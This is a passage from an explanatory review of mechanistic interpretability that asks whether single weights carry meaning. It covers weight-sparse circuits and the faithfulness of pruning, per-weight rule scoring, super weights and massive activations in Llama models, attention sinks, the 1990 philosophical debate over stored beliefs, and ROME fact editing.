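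| Token | Quote detector | Quote type |
|---|---|---|
| Open bracket and double quote | 1 | 1 |
| Open bracket and single quote | 1 | −1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The last token's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to whichever earlier token opened the string and copies its type signal to the last token. The model then writes a double quote if the signal is positive and a single quote if it is negative.

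If D is 1 for a double quote and S is 1 for a single quote, the detector signal is D + S and the type signal is D − S. The same arithmetic made the mixtures of French and legal language hard to read, but here each combination corresponds to something a person would naturally want to know about the token. A reader can also describe each of the nine weights in words. For example, one makes a double quote raise the detector signal.

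Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit they interpreted by hand and checked some of their simplifications on ordinary code. Replacing the query with a true constant raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for deleting it. The constant therefore accounts for most of the query's effect, but about a sixth comes from variation that describing the query as constant leaves out.

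The circuit's four main components (the two neurons, the channel that queries and keys share, and the value channel) have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 presumably do something on other kinds of text. Some nodes kept the same meaning across all the training text, while others did not. An explanation of a weight based on one task can therefore be correct for that task but leave out most of what the weight does.

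### Whether a pruned circuit shows what the model does

A more basic problem is that the search for a small circuit may find one that the original network never used. Earlier work gave reason for this concern by showing that similar methods of switching off parts of a network can solve vision tasks even when the network's weights are random. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested for the problem in two-layer transformers trained on simple English stories.

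Drori also tested the search on a nonsense task. The model normally completes "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and a similar sentence about Mia with "she". Drori instead searched for a circuit that completes sentences about men with "is" and sentences about women with "when", and found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the search does find real computation more easily than invented computation. But the network still appeared to contain a small circuit for the nonsense rule, even though nothing in its training would have taught it that rule.

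Other tests compared individual nodes before and after pruning (the removal of everything outside the circuit). In the original network, the important attention head in the pronoun task attends from the last word back to the name. In the pruned circuit, it attends equally to every token, and the circuit still gets the right answer because the remaining value channels are close to zero except on names. Another node detects questions in the pruned network, but its activation in the original network does not predict whether a sentence is a question. Labels based on how these nodes behave in the pruned circuit would therefore not describe what they do in the original network.

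The circuits could also make the wrong predictions on new sentences. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori ran the search only on sentences with one male and one female name, for which two rules work equally well:

- Choose the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Choose the pronoun that does not match the second name.

Sentences with two names of the same gender distinguish the rules. The original model answered 81% of these correctly, so it mostly did not rely on the second name. Drori repeated the search 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero in these same-gender sentences.

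Normalization can also compensate for what pruning removes. Suppose that ten nodes each add 1 in the direction of the correct answer and that the whole residual stream has a length of 20. If normalization rescales the stream to a length of 1, the signal becomes 10/20 = 0.5. Now suppose that pruning removes everything except one of these nodes, which shrinks the stream to a length of 2. After normalization, the signal is still 1/2 = 0.5. When Drori fixed the scaling at the original network's values, the circuits became much larger. They handled the same-gender sentences better in a model with 3,072 channels but worse in one with 1,024, so normalization explains only part of the problem.

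### Replies to the objection

Gao and colleagues had already said that their circuits were not fully faithful. The circuits often failed a strict test that replaces every supposedly irrelevant activation with values it takes on other texts. They argued that fixing these activations at their averages was still a reasonable test, because putting a network into an unusual state should hurt its performance far more often than it helps.

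That argument would be convincing if the deleted nodes were chosen at random, but the search looks through an enormous number of combinations for the few that help. Deleting a node that pushes against the desired answer has the same effect as adding one that pushes toward it, so a search can build a behavior out of deletions. A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition, which splits the weights into simpler parts, reported the same problem in that work. The commenter suggested letting an adversary delete or restore any nodes outside the circuit to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit passes only if it still works. The adversary has to make one choice for a whole batch of texts so that it can't exploit random noise.

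Another commenter was surprised that setting nodes to zero produced smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, since their own experiments had generally shown the opposite. This matters because Drori used zeros for the rest of the project. Drori says averages might have given more faithful circuits but would have needed about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task.

Some evidence for the original circuits does not depend on the pruned network. When Gao and colleagues deleted a circuit's nodes from the full network, it could no longer do the task. This shows that the nodes matter, though perhaps not in the way the circuit suggests. The evidence is stronger for the bracket-counting circuit, which correctly predicted mistakes that the full network makes. Drori criticizes only the pruning method and takes no position on whether training with sparse weights is promising.

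### Removing one weight and describing where it matters

Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim avoid the search for circuits entirely. They change one weight and leave the rest of the network as it is, so no other part can take on a new role because its neighbors are missing. As Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, report, they set themselves the goal of writing a short program that correctly predicts when a given weight matters. Their study appeared in July 2026. It tests a weight in four steps:

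1. Set the weight to zero, run the network on a large collection of text, and record how much its predictions change at each token. The measure of change is the KL divergence.
2. Rank the tokens by this change and keep the top ones that together account for 90% of the total.
3. Show these tokens in context to a language model, which writes about 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. For each position in a text, a rule answers yes or no. It can examine the token there and up to eight tokens on either side.
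4. Score the rules, choose the best one, and score it again on text that the language model has not seen.

To score a rule, the researchers run the network twice more. In one run, they zero the weight everywhere except where the rule answers yes. In the other, they zero it everywhere except where the rule answers no. Writing L for the cross-entropy loss,

recovery = 1 − (L_yes − L_intact) / (L_ablated − L_intact)

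inverse = 1 − (L_no − L_intact) / (L_ablated − L_intact)

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse).

Recovery is the share of the damage that disappears when the weight is active only where the rule applies. Inverse is the share that disappears when the weight is active only where the rule does not apply. A good rule has a recovery close to 1 and an inverse close to 0.

As an invented example, suppose that the rule is "the token is *import* or *from*", two keywords that load other code in Python:

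| Where the weight is active | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| Everywhere (intact) | 2.3400 |
| Nowhere (ablated) | 2.3440 |
| Only where the rule holds | 2.3405 |
| Only where it does not hold | 2.3434 |

Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0040. Restoring the weight only at the keywords leaves 0.0005 of this increase, so recovery is 1 − 0.0005/0.0040 = 0.875. Restoring it everywhere except the keywords leaves 0.0034, so inverse is 1 − 0.0034/0.0040 = 0.15. The score is the smaller of recovery (0.875) and 1 − inverse (0.85), which is 0.85.

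Here, recovery and inverse add up to 1.025. They would always add up to 1 if the weight affected each token's prediction separately, but attention carries information forward, so a weight that is active at one token can also change the predictions at later ones.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call a weight interpretable if recovery is at least 0.75, inverse is at most 0.25, and the rule holds at no more than half of all positions. The last condition excludes a rule that holds at every position, which would have perfect recovery. A rule that holds at random positions has a recovery roughly equal to the share of positions where it holds, so the same condition limits its recovery to about 0.5 at most, below the 0.75 threshold.

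One real weight in the sparse Python model is much like the invented one. Removing it raises the loss by 0.00042 nats. A rule for *import* and *from* recovers nearly all of that increase, and the inverse is about zero. Most effects are smaller, and across all the models in the study they range from about a thousandth of a nat to less than a millionth. The method therefore starts from the individual tokens where the predictions change rather than from the average loss.

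### How many weights pass

The researchers sampled nonzero weights from two sparse models, one from Gao and colleagues and one from Drori. They also sampled from two dense models: one that Drori had trained on the same stories, and Pythia-70m, a small language model trained on many kinds of text.

A score can depend on which texts are in the test set, so the researchers repeated the scoring on ten separate sets of unseen text. They then calculated how much of the variation in scores between weights was consistent across the sets. In the sparse models, 85–90% of the variation was consistent, so the scores were mostly stable properties of the weights. In Pythia, only 47% of it was consistent.

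The strictest count includes a weight only if its score on unseen text passes the threshold and is also clearly above what an uninterpretable weight would get, allowing for this variation:

| Model | Share of nonzero weights |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, mixed text | 0.4% |

The published summaries give higher numbers than the table. The study's earlier conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17–35% for the sparse models and 5–9% for the dense ones, which are the shares of weights that passed a single check on unseen text. The summary of the July version gives 12–31% for the sparse models, compared with 9.6% and 15.0% in the table, so it must also use a more lenient count. The difference is proportionally largest for the dense models,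 where almost no weights seem interpretable once the count allows for chance.

The two models trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison because they used the same text. In that comparison, sparse training raised the share from 1.5% to 9.6%. The gap between the Python model and Pythia is harder to interpret because code has many fixed keywords and punctuation marks that make rules easy to write.

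The percentages also depend on the language model that writes the rules. The researchers tried four models, and the share that passed the ordinary threshold differed by up to about 30 percentage points, with stronger models finding more good rules. The order of the four networks stayed the same with every model, and also when the researchers changed the threshold or the number of candidate rules. The claim that sparse weights are easier to describe than dense ones is therefore much safer than the claim that 15% of them can be described.

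The counts in the table exclude weights of zero, which are trivial to explain. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that with the zeros included, the great majority of weights in a sparse model have an explanation. This is correct, but the counts without zeros are more informative. We can infer little about what the model learned in training from the zeros, because the experimenters fixed their number in advance.

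Some of the dense models' failures may occur because removing a single weight has too small an effect. In the sparse networks, weights that do more damage when removed are more likely to have a good rule, and a dense network has far fewer weights with large effects. The score divides one difference in loss by another, so when both are tiny it mostly measures noise. The low scores show that this method can't reliably identify when a typical dense weight matters, but they don't show that the weight has no describable role. Like any ablation of a single weight, the test also depends on the choice of coordinates.

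### A neuron for digits and a neuron for speech verbs

One neuron in the sparse Python model activates mainly on numbers, so a researcher looking at its activations would label it "digits". It has nine nonzero incoming weights, each with its own rule. Some weights matter for single-digit numbers, some for two-digit or three-digit ones, and others for numbers in general or for other tokens. The label "digits" summarizes several more specific connections. A few of the nine weights change the loss by less than 0.00001 nats, so their rules deserve little confidence.

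A neuron in Drori's sparse story model shows more of what individual weights can add. Its strongest positive values occur on verbs of speech such as "announced" and "whispered", and its strongest negative ones on "is" and "are". It has 86 nonzero incoming weights, of which the researchers studied the 20 with the largest effect on any single token. These fell into five groups:

| Group | Weights | Where they matter |
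|---|---|---|
| Speech verbs | 6 | "said", "whispered", "shouted" |
| Mental verbs | 3 | "thought", "believed", "understood" |
| Modal verbs | 1 | "would", "could" |
| Punctuation | 7 | Commas and periods between clauses |
| Specific words | 3 | "as", "called out", verbs of physical action |

The first group raises the neuron's activation, and the groups for mental and modal verbs lower it. This suggests that the network has to distinguish "said" from "thought". The two verbs occur in similar places in a story, so "thought" would probably activate the neuron too without this suppression. A list of the texts that activate the neuron would not show the suppression, because the suppressed verbs would not appear in it.

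The rules vary widely in quality. The one for "as" has a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22. Recovery above 1 means that the network predicts better with the weight active only at "as" than with it active everywhere. The weight therefore improves predictions at "as" and slightly worsens them elsewhere, much like the interference weights in dense models. The rule for modal verbs fails the test, with a recovery of only 0.27. The researchers kept it in the table of groups because it fits with its neighbors, which is a reasonable guess but not a result of the method. The 66 weights they left out had effects too small to measure.

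### Rules that need to look back

Whether a weight counts as interpretable also depends on what a rule is allowed to examine. One weight in the Python model helps keep it from closing a string too early. The weight matters at positions inside an open string, but a quotation mark alone does not show whether it opens or closes a string.

When the language model could write rules about the current token only, its best rule for this weight scored −0.98. When the rules could also use tokens up to eight positions back, the best one scored 0.83, well above the threshold. The weight was the same in both cases, so the low first score resulted from the rules available. That score somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the model proposed poor single-token rules. Picking positions at random would have scored above zero, so some other single-token rule would have done better.

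An eight-token window is still narrow. A rule cannot use the start of a string 20 tokens back, the grammatical subject of a sentence, or whether a phrase refers to a person, unless a nearby token indicates it. A weight that depends on such information would fail the test even if its role were easy to describe, so the study's rates are too low in this respect. The window may matter more for larger models, whose weights presumably depend more often on distant or abstract properties of a text.

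In another respect the rates overstate how meaningful the weights are, because a rule can pass without naming a concept a person would recognize. Most of the rules are lists of tokens, such as "the token is a digit" or "the token is *th*, *ode* or *b*". The second rule predicts accurately when its weight matters, but it doesn't explain what the three fragments have in common or why the network treats them alike. The rules were also checked on text from the same kind of source as the text used to write them, so nobody knows how well they hold on unusual inputs.

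### Knowing when a weight matters without knowing what it does

The study tests only one of the four things that "this number has a meaning" can mean, namely that one can say when the number matters. As Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge, a rule describes the inputs on which a weight makes a difference, but not what difference it makes.

Suppose a residual channel has a high value at digits and feeds into two neurons with weights of 0.5 and −0.5. Removing either weight changes the predictions at digits, so both could get the same rule with the same score. But when a digit appears, the first weight raises its neuron's activation and the second lowers it.

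The sign of a weight only partly fills this gap, because a negative weight on a channel with a negative value raises a neuron's activation. The sparse Python model uses both positive and negative activations. Lin and colleagues describe a neuron in it whose activation is most negative at the function name *sorted* and most positive at the keyword *for*. Explaining what a weight into this neuron computes requires the weight's sign, the values that the channel takes where the rule holds, and the neuron's effect on later layers. The researchers worked all of this out by hand for the quote-closing circuit, and the automatic method does part of this work for thousands of weights.

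Finding a good rule for a single weight is still a considerable achievement. Anyone can check the rule on new text, where its score will drop if it fails. Few descriptions of neurons are tested this directly.

### Making a trained network sparse afterwards

Because sparse training takes so much compute, several groups have looked for ways to get similar benefits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a small dense one, with translation layers called bridges that convert the activations of each into those of the other. They then took a text with a double-quoted string and changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value for a single quote. When they used the bridge to apply this change to the dense model, it became much more likely to write a single quote. The dense model seems to use something like the quote type too, but as a pattern over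 many channels. A similar experiment with a channel for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to rewrite the matrices of a finished model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a dense matrix W by a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. This creates a set of intermediate units. Each unit adds up a few inputs, weighted by its column of A, and passes the result to a few outputs through its row of B. The method chooses A and B to make AB behave like W on activations that occur in practice, so errors can be larger in directions that the model rarely uses.

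In several GPT-2 and Qwen models with one matrix replaced, this method needed less than 1% as much data as competing methods to match the original model equally well. Circuits built from its units also needed fewer connections to do the same tasks. The researchers compared the method with exact factorizations into dense matrices to check that the saving came from the zeros and not just from splitting a matrix in two. They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, but had to retrain the nonzero entries to correct the accumulated errors.

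A unit with few connections can still be hard to interpret. The units in a rewritten MLP matrix still connect to the residual channels of a dense model, and most of those channels have no special role, so a unit that reads from only five of them may be reading five mixtures of features. Yan and colleagues also test their circuits by freezing the unselected units at their averages, so Drori's objection may apply to these tests too.

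Deleting weights from a trained model may not make its circuits smaller. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) describes vision transformers in which pruning made the weights more modular. With the normalization scales held fixed, the circuits in four pruned models were larger than those in the dense model by 0.57% to 0.84% of all nodes. Some of this increase may come from the ablation method, because for one model with 90% of its weights removed, the difference was no longer clear when ablated activations were replaced with activations from other images instead of averages. Gao and colleagues' networks had to learn their tasks under a limit on nonzero weights, whereas these models learned theirs with dense weights and had most of them removed afterward.

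## Single weights whose removal breaks a model

In the study by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, removing one weight raised the loss by at most about a thousandth of a nat. Large dense models contain a few weights with far bigger effects. Setting one of them to zero can raise the loss by more than 5 nats and leave the model unable to write a sentence. If more important weights carried more meaning, these would be among the most meaningful in the network.

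### One weight out of seven billion

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call these weights "super weights" in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. The one in Llama-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, is in the third MLP layer and connects neuron 7003 to residual channel 3968. They set it to zero. For comparison, they kept it and set the 7,000 largest other weights to zero, some of them larger than the super weight.

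| Weights set to zero | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| The super weight | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| 7,000 other large weights | 6.08 | 69.2% |

Removing the single weight raises the loss by about 5.4 nats, while removing the 7,000 others together raises it by 0.07. This damage comes from taking a weight away, unlike the damage from bit flips that turn a weight into a number like 10³⁷.

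Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined have at most three super weights, and the highest count was six. All the super weights are in the output matrices of MLP layers, usually early ones. A similar effect occurs in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that deleting three of the 6,144 experts in a Qwen3 model made its output repetitive and uninformative.

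### From the weight to a massive activation

If one neuron in an MLP layer has an activation of 500 and an outgoing weight of 2 (invented numbers), it adds 1,000 to a residual channel, and the other neurons' contributions hardly matter. This makes super weights easy to find. Yu and colleagues run the model on a single prompt and look for a layer with a spike in both its neuron activations and its output. The super weight is the one connecting the neuron that spikes to the output channel that spikes.

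The spike in the output is a massive activation. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described these in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* before anyone traced them to single weights. In Llama 2 7B, a typical entry of the residual stream has a magnitude of about 0.2, but up to four entries reach hundreds or thousands. These entries occur in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. The extreme channels that Dettmers found, by contrast, have large values at many tokens.

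The super weight of Llama 2 7B connects neuron 7890 to channel 2533. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, found the same neuron and channel while investigating why models pay so much attention to the first token. In Llama-7B, removing the super weight also shrinks the massive activation by 75%.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest explanation of how the activation gets so large. Each neuron in these models is gated, which means it computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. In the neurons that produce the large activation, the two sets of weights are nearly proportional, and the nonlinear function barely changes the sum it receives. The neuron therefore roughly squares a single sum, so a sum of 3 gives about 9 and a sum of 30 gives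 about 900. A token whose vector points in the right direction gets an enormous activation, and almost every other token gets a small one.

The first token nearly always points in that direction, whatever word it is. It has no earlier tokens to attend to, so the attention heads apply the same fixed matrix to it in every text. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary tokens produce a massive activation when they come first. Li and colleagues add that later tokens, unlike the first, receive averages over several tokens, which evens out their values.

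The activation then stays in the residual stream until one or more layers near the end of the network add a similar value with the opposite sign and cancel it.

Some details remain in dispute. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models. It reports that one channel in the input to the MLP layer controls the spike, which appears once that channel's value passes a threshold.

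### From the massive activation to attention sinks

The next layer receives the stream through RMSNorm, which removes most of the activation's size. Suppose the stream has four channels and the first token's vector is (1000, 1, −2, 3). RMSNorm divides it by about 500 and gives (2, 0.002, −0.004, 0.006). If the first entry were 2,000, the result would be (2, 0.001, −0.002, 0.003). Both results are nearly (2, 0, 0, 0), so the other channels' information about the token has almost disappeared. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed in Qwen3-4B that the first token's vector keeps nearly the same direction across different texts.

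An attention head computes its key from this vector, so the first token's key is also nearly constant. In many heads, most queries line up with that key, so the head gives the first token a large share of its attention. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A common explanation is that the softmax makes a head's attention proportions add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to fetch still has to put its attention somewhere. The sparse model that counted brackets had a built-in sink for this purpose, but Llama models have none and use the first token instead. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), heads fetch nearly the same thing from such tokens no matter which token is attending to them, so it works like a bias.

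Without the super weight, the model's predictions shift toward very common tokens. In Llama-7B, removing it roughly doubled the probability of "the", and raised the probability of the period about fivefold and the comma about tenfold. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, but without the super weight its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

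Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress stopwords, which are common words with little meaning of their own, because removing a super weight makes stopwords more probable. That would tie the weight to something like a concept. A simpler explanation is that a model that can no longer use the context does best by guessing frequent tokens, so many kinds of severe damage might make stopwords more probable. Comparing the removal of a super weight with other damage that raises the loss equally would help decide between the two explanations.

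### Removing the published weights and removing the largest ones

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) identified super weights by activation spikes in some cases and by size in others. The two methods gave very different results.

They checked whether the same weights produce spikes on every text by running OLMo-1B, a model with 1.28 billion weights, on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Nine positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 passages, and the next most common position did so in 63.3% of them. The spikes are therefore a stable property of this model. But the nine positions are spread over many layers, and Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for OLMo-1B, both in the same early layer. Consistent spikes alone don't show that the model depends on a weight.

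Subramanian and colleagues then set weights to zero in ten models. In five, they used published positions found with the spike method, and in the other five they chose the two largest weights in the MLP output matrices. The table gives some of the results. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions, most with four possible answers.

| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
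|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 published | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 published | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 published | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 published | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 largest | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 largest | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |

Perplexity rose by a factor of 3,663 in OLMo-1B and by even more in OLMo-7B. OLMo-7B still lost less accuracy, probably because choosing among a few given answers is easier than producing text.

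Removing the largest weights had no measurable effect in the five models where the researchers tried it. They take this as evidence that not all language models depend on super weights. The evidence is weak, because Yu and colleagues had already found that a weight's size is a poor way to identify super weights. The five models may contain super weights at positions that nobody tested.

### Training only selected weights

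If a few weights matter so much, adjusting only those might be an efficient way to teach a model a new task. Subramanian and colleagues tried this with OLMo-1B, using 2,251 training questions from ARC-Easy. They let training change the selected weights and held all the others fixed:

| Weights trained | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.65% |
| Super weights | 100 | 25.30% |
| Super weights | 4,096 | 26.30% |
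| Super weights and their neighbors in the matrix | about 36,864 | 25.59% |
| Random weights in MLP output matrices | 4,096 | 64.18% |

Training the "super weights" reduced the model to guessing, while training the same number of random weights did no harm. The random-weight experiment ran only once. An ordinary LoRA adapter in the same study scored 66.9% in one run but averaged 62.9% over ten others, so the apparent gain of 3.5 points from training random weights could be luck. The gap of almost 38 points between training random weights and training super weights is much too large to be luck.

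It is less clear which weights caused the collapse. The researchers describe ranking the weights by size, but in discussing limitations they write that the training used the published positions. Only two published positions exist for OLMo-1B, so nearly all of the 100 to 8,192 trained weights must have come from another list, presumably the ranking by size. Most were therefore large weights that nobody had shown to be indispensable. Training the two published weights alone, and then the large weights without those two, would show which ones cause the collapse.

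The proposed explanation is a feedback loop in which a large weight produces a large activation, a large gradient and a large update. The trained weights changed by about 8% on average and 31% at most. Changes of that size don't fully explain the damage, since Llama-7B lost less than one point of accuracy when 7,000 large weights were removed. But that was a different model, and training can push thousands of weights in directions that fit a few questions and worsen performance on everything else. The loss on the training questions did fall while the perplexity on other text rose sharply.

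### Whether a super weight encodes a constant

The most plausible meaning for a super weight is that it supplies a constant that the network needs, as a bias does. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this idea on the massive activations of Llama 2 7B:

| Change to the massive activations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
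| Set to their averages over 100 texts | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Setting the activations to their averages removes only their variation between texts, and the model performs just as well without that variation. Its performance depends on the activations being present, but these tests detected no information in them about the text.

The weight may contribute more than the constant. Yu and colleagues removed the super weight from Llama-7B and then restored the massive activation by hand. Average accuracy rose from 35.1% to 50.1%, recovering only about two fifths of what the model had lost. The weight's effect on channel 3968 at all the other tokens could account for the rest. Alternatively, the model may need several massive activations, as Llama 2 7B does, and they restored only one. The 50.1% figure is also doubtful, because two of the seven test scores match the intact model's to the second decimal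 place while another is 12.8% instead of 73.5%.

The constant's exact value seems to matter little as long as it is large enough. This is expected from the RMSNorm example, where doubling a value that already dwarfs the others hardly changes the result. When Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by various factors up to 3, some increases improved accuracy slightly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model without weight decay, and its largest activation grew from 3,818 to 12,275 with no benefit to its predictions.

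Other models predict text equally well without such a constant. Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed the architecture and trained the model again from the beginning. The sink ratio in their results measures how common attention sinks are:

| Architecture | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Normalization moved to layer outputs, queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
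| Attention with gates that depend on the current token's vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

The second model has sinks without massive activations, and the third has few of either. Sun, Chen and colleagues had earlier found that massive activations do not form if the attention layers have explicit biases. A trained Llama model needs its constant because its other weights were learned with it in place, but language modeling does not require one.

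The constant may also have a purpose during training, since a very large value in the stream shrinks the gradients that pass back through normalization at that token. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an experiment in which reducing gradients in another way suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place.

### An indispensable weight without a concept

A super weight clearly matters, and researchers can say roughly what it computes. In Llama 2 7B, the super weight turns a strong activation of neuron 7890 into a huge value in channel 2533, which helps make the token an attention sink. No one has as good an account of a typical weight in a dense model.

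The case that the massive activation stands for something is much weaker. One could argue that it represents "this is the first token". Li and colleagues came close to testing this when they prevented the token at index 10 from attending to any earlier token. That token became a new sink, so later heads treated it much as they treat the first token. The activation can therefore be said to mark a token as a place to leave spare attention. But this mark concerns how the network manages attention and carries no information about the text. Sinks appear even when the text is a sequence of random tokens.

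As with any single weight, the effect of removing a super weight depends on the coordinates. Applying a Hadamard rotation like QuaRot's to the 4,096 residual channels of Llama 2 7B would turn the large weight from neuron 7890 to channel 2533 into 4,096 weights, each 1/64 as large. Removing one of them would weaken the neuron's contribution in the original direction by about 0.02%, which should do almost no damage. The rotated model would therefore no longer have that super weight.

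## Facts and skills held by groups of weights

Removing a super weight damages nearly everything a model does, so it reveals little about where the model stores any particular fact. Most facts and skills presumably depend on many weights. Each fact or skill might have its own identifiable group of weights, or all of them might be stored together across all the weights. Philosophers argued about this in the early 1990s, using a network with only 68 weights.

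### A network that learned 16 propositions

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a small network to judge statements such as "Dogs have fur". It has 16 inputs, four hidden neurons and one output. Eight inputs encode the subject and eight encode the property, so dogs are 11000011 and fur is 00001111. An output close to 1 means true and an output close to 0 means false. The training list contained 16 propositions, and the dashes mark combinations that were not on it:

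| | Fur | Paws | Fleas | Legs | Scales | Fins | Gills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | True | True | True | True | False | False | – |
| Cats | True | True | True | – | – | False | False |
| Fish | – | – | False | False | True | True | True |

The trained network also judged correctly that cats have legs and that they do not have scales.

A network without hidden neurons could not have learned this list. If the output depended on one weighted sum, the sums for "dogs have legs" and "fish have scales" would add up to the same total as those for "dogs have scales" and "fish have legs", because the two pairs switch on the same inputs. But the first two statements are true and the last two are false, so the totals would have to differ. The hidden neurons must therefore respond to combinations of subject and property.

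Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same list plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, and nobody could identify a part of the second network that held the extra proposition.

### The argument that no part of the weights holds a belief

In everyday psychology, beliefs are separate items that a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. A person can also draw a conclusion from one belief and not another. If Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service, he could infer from either fact that the butler's alibi is a lie, and it makes sense to ask which one he used. Ramsey and colleagues call this picture "propositional modularity".

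They argue that the network has nothing like it. Every judgment depends on many weights, and each weight helps store many propositions. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a part in the network's judgment that cats have paws. They add that the networks that store this information share no feature describable in terms of weights and neurons. They conclude that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things. They take no position on how human memory actually works.

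The differences between the two networks don't show how one of them stored "Fish have eggs". Unless both started from the same random weights, they would probably have differed in many places even with identical training lists, if only because training can put the hidden neurons in a different order.

### Replies to the argument

The most important of the objections that Ramsey and colleagues discuss is that the network might store each proposition separately in a way that is hard to see. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, but someone who knew the addresses could still erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out such a hidden code and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they leave it to critics to show that one is likely.

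Another suggestion is that the belief is the pattern of activations in the four hidden neurons when the network reads "Dogs have fur". They reply that people keep beliefs for years without using them, but the pattern exists only while the network processes the statement. They also reject the idea that the belief is a lasting disposition to produce the pattern, because the same weights produce all such dispositions, so one can't be active while another is idle.

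The philosopher Andy Clark replied that they were looking at the wrong level of description. Networks with very different weights can share similar clusters of activation patterns for their inputs. Paul Smolensky looked for the common feature in the weights themselves. Each possible setting of the network's 68 weights and five biases can be treated as a point in a 73-dimensional space. The settings that make the network accept "Dogs have fur" form a region of that space, and both trained networks lie inside it. This defines the belief precisely in terms of weights, but it doesn't show that the belief can act separately from others.

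Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel addressed that point in 1994 with a counterexample, in which representations share the same units and connections but can still be separate causes because they are not all causally active together. The earlier neuron with mixed inputs illustrates this. Its two weights determine its response to both French and legal language, but when a legal text contains no French, only the response to legal language affects the output.

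Others deny that beliefs depend on how the brain stores them. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* compares the case to quantum physics, which doesn't support the everyday view of solid objects but doesn't imply that there are no tables either. Bogdan (2015) argues that commonsense psychology is a practice of sharing information about people and doesn't assume any particular design of the mind. Stich himself later argued, with Ravenscroft, that "folk psychology", a term in the original argument, is ambiguous (*What is folk psychology?*, 1994). These replies may defend the existence of beliefs, but they don't show how to find a fact in a set of weights.

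Experiments can settle only one part of the dispute, which is whether networks contain a hidden code. If a network stores facts separately, researchers should be able to change one fact without changing the others, and to find inputs for which the network doesn't use the weights that store a particular fact.

### Changing one fact in a language model

The best-known method for changing a fact is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing a single matrix. The method treats the last matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key k is the list of neuron activations at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", and the value Wk is what the layer adds to the residual stream there. The software searches for a new value v that makes the model answer "Rome" and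 replaces W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The matrix C records how strongly the neurons tend to be active, separately and together, on ordinary text.

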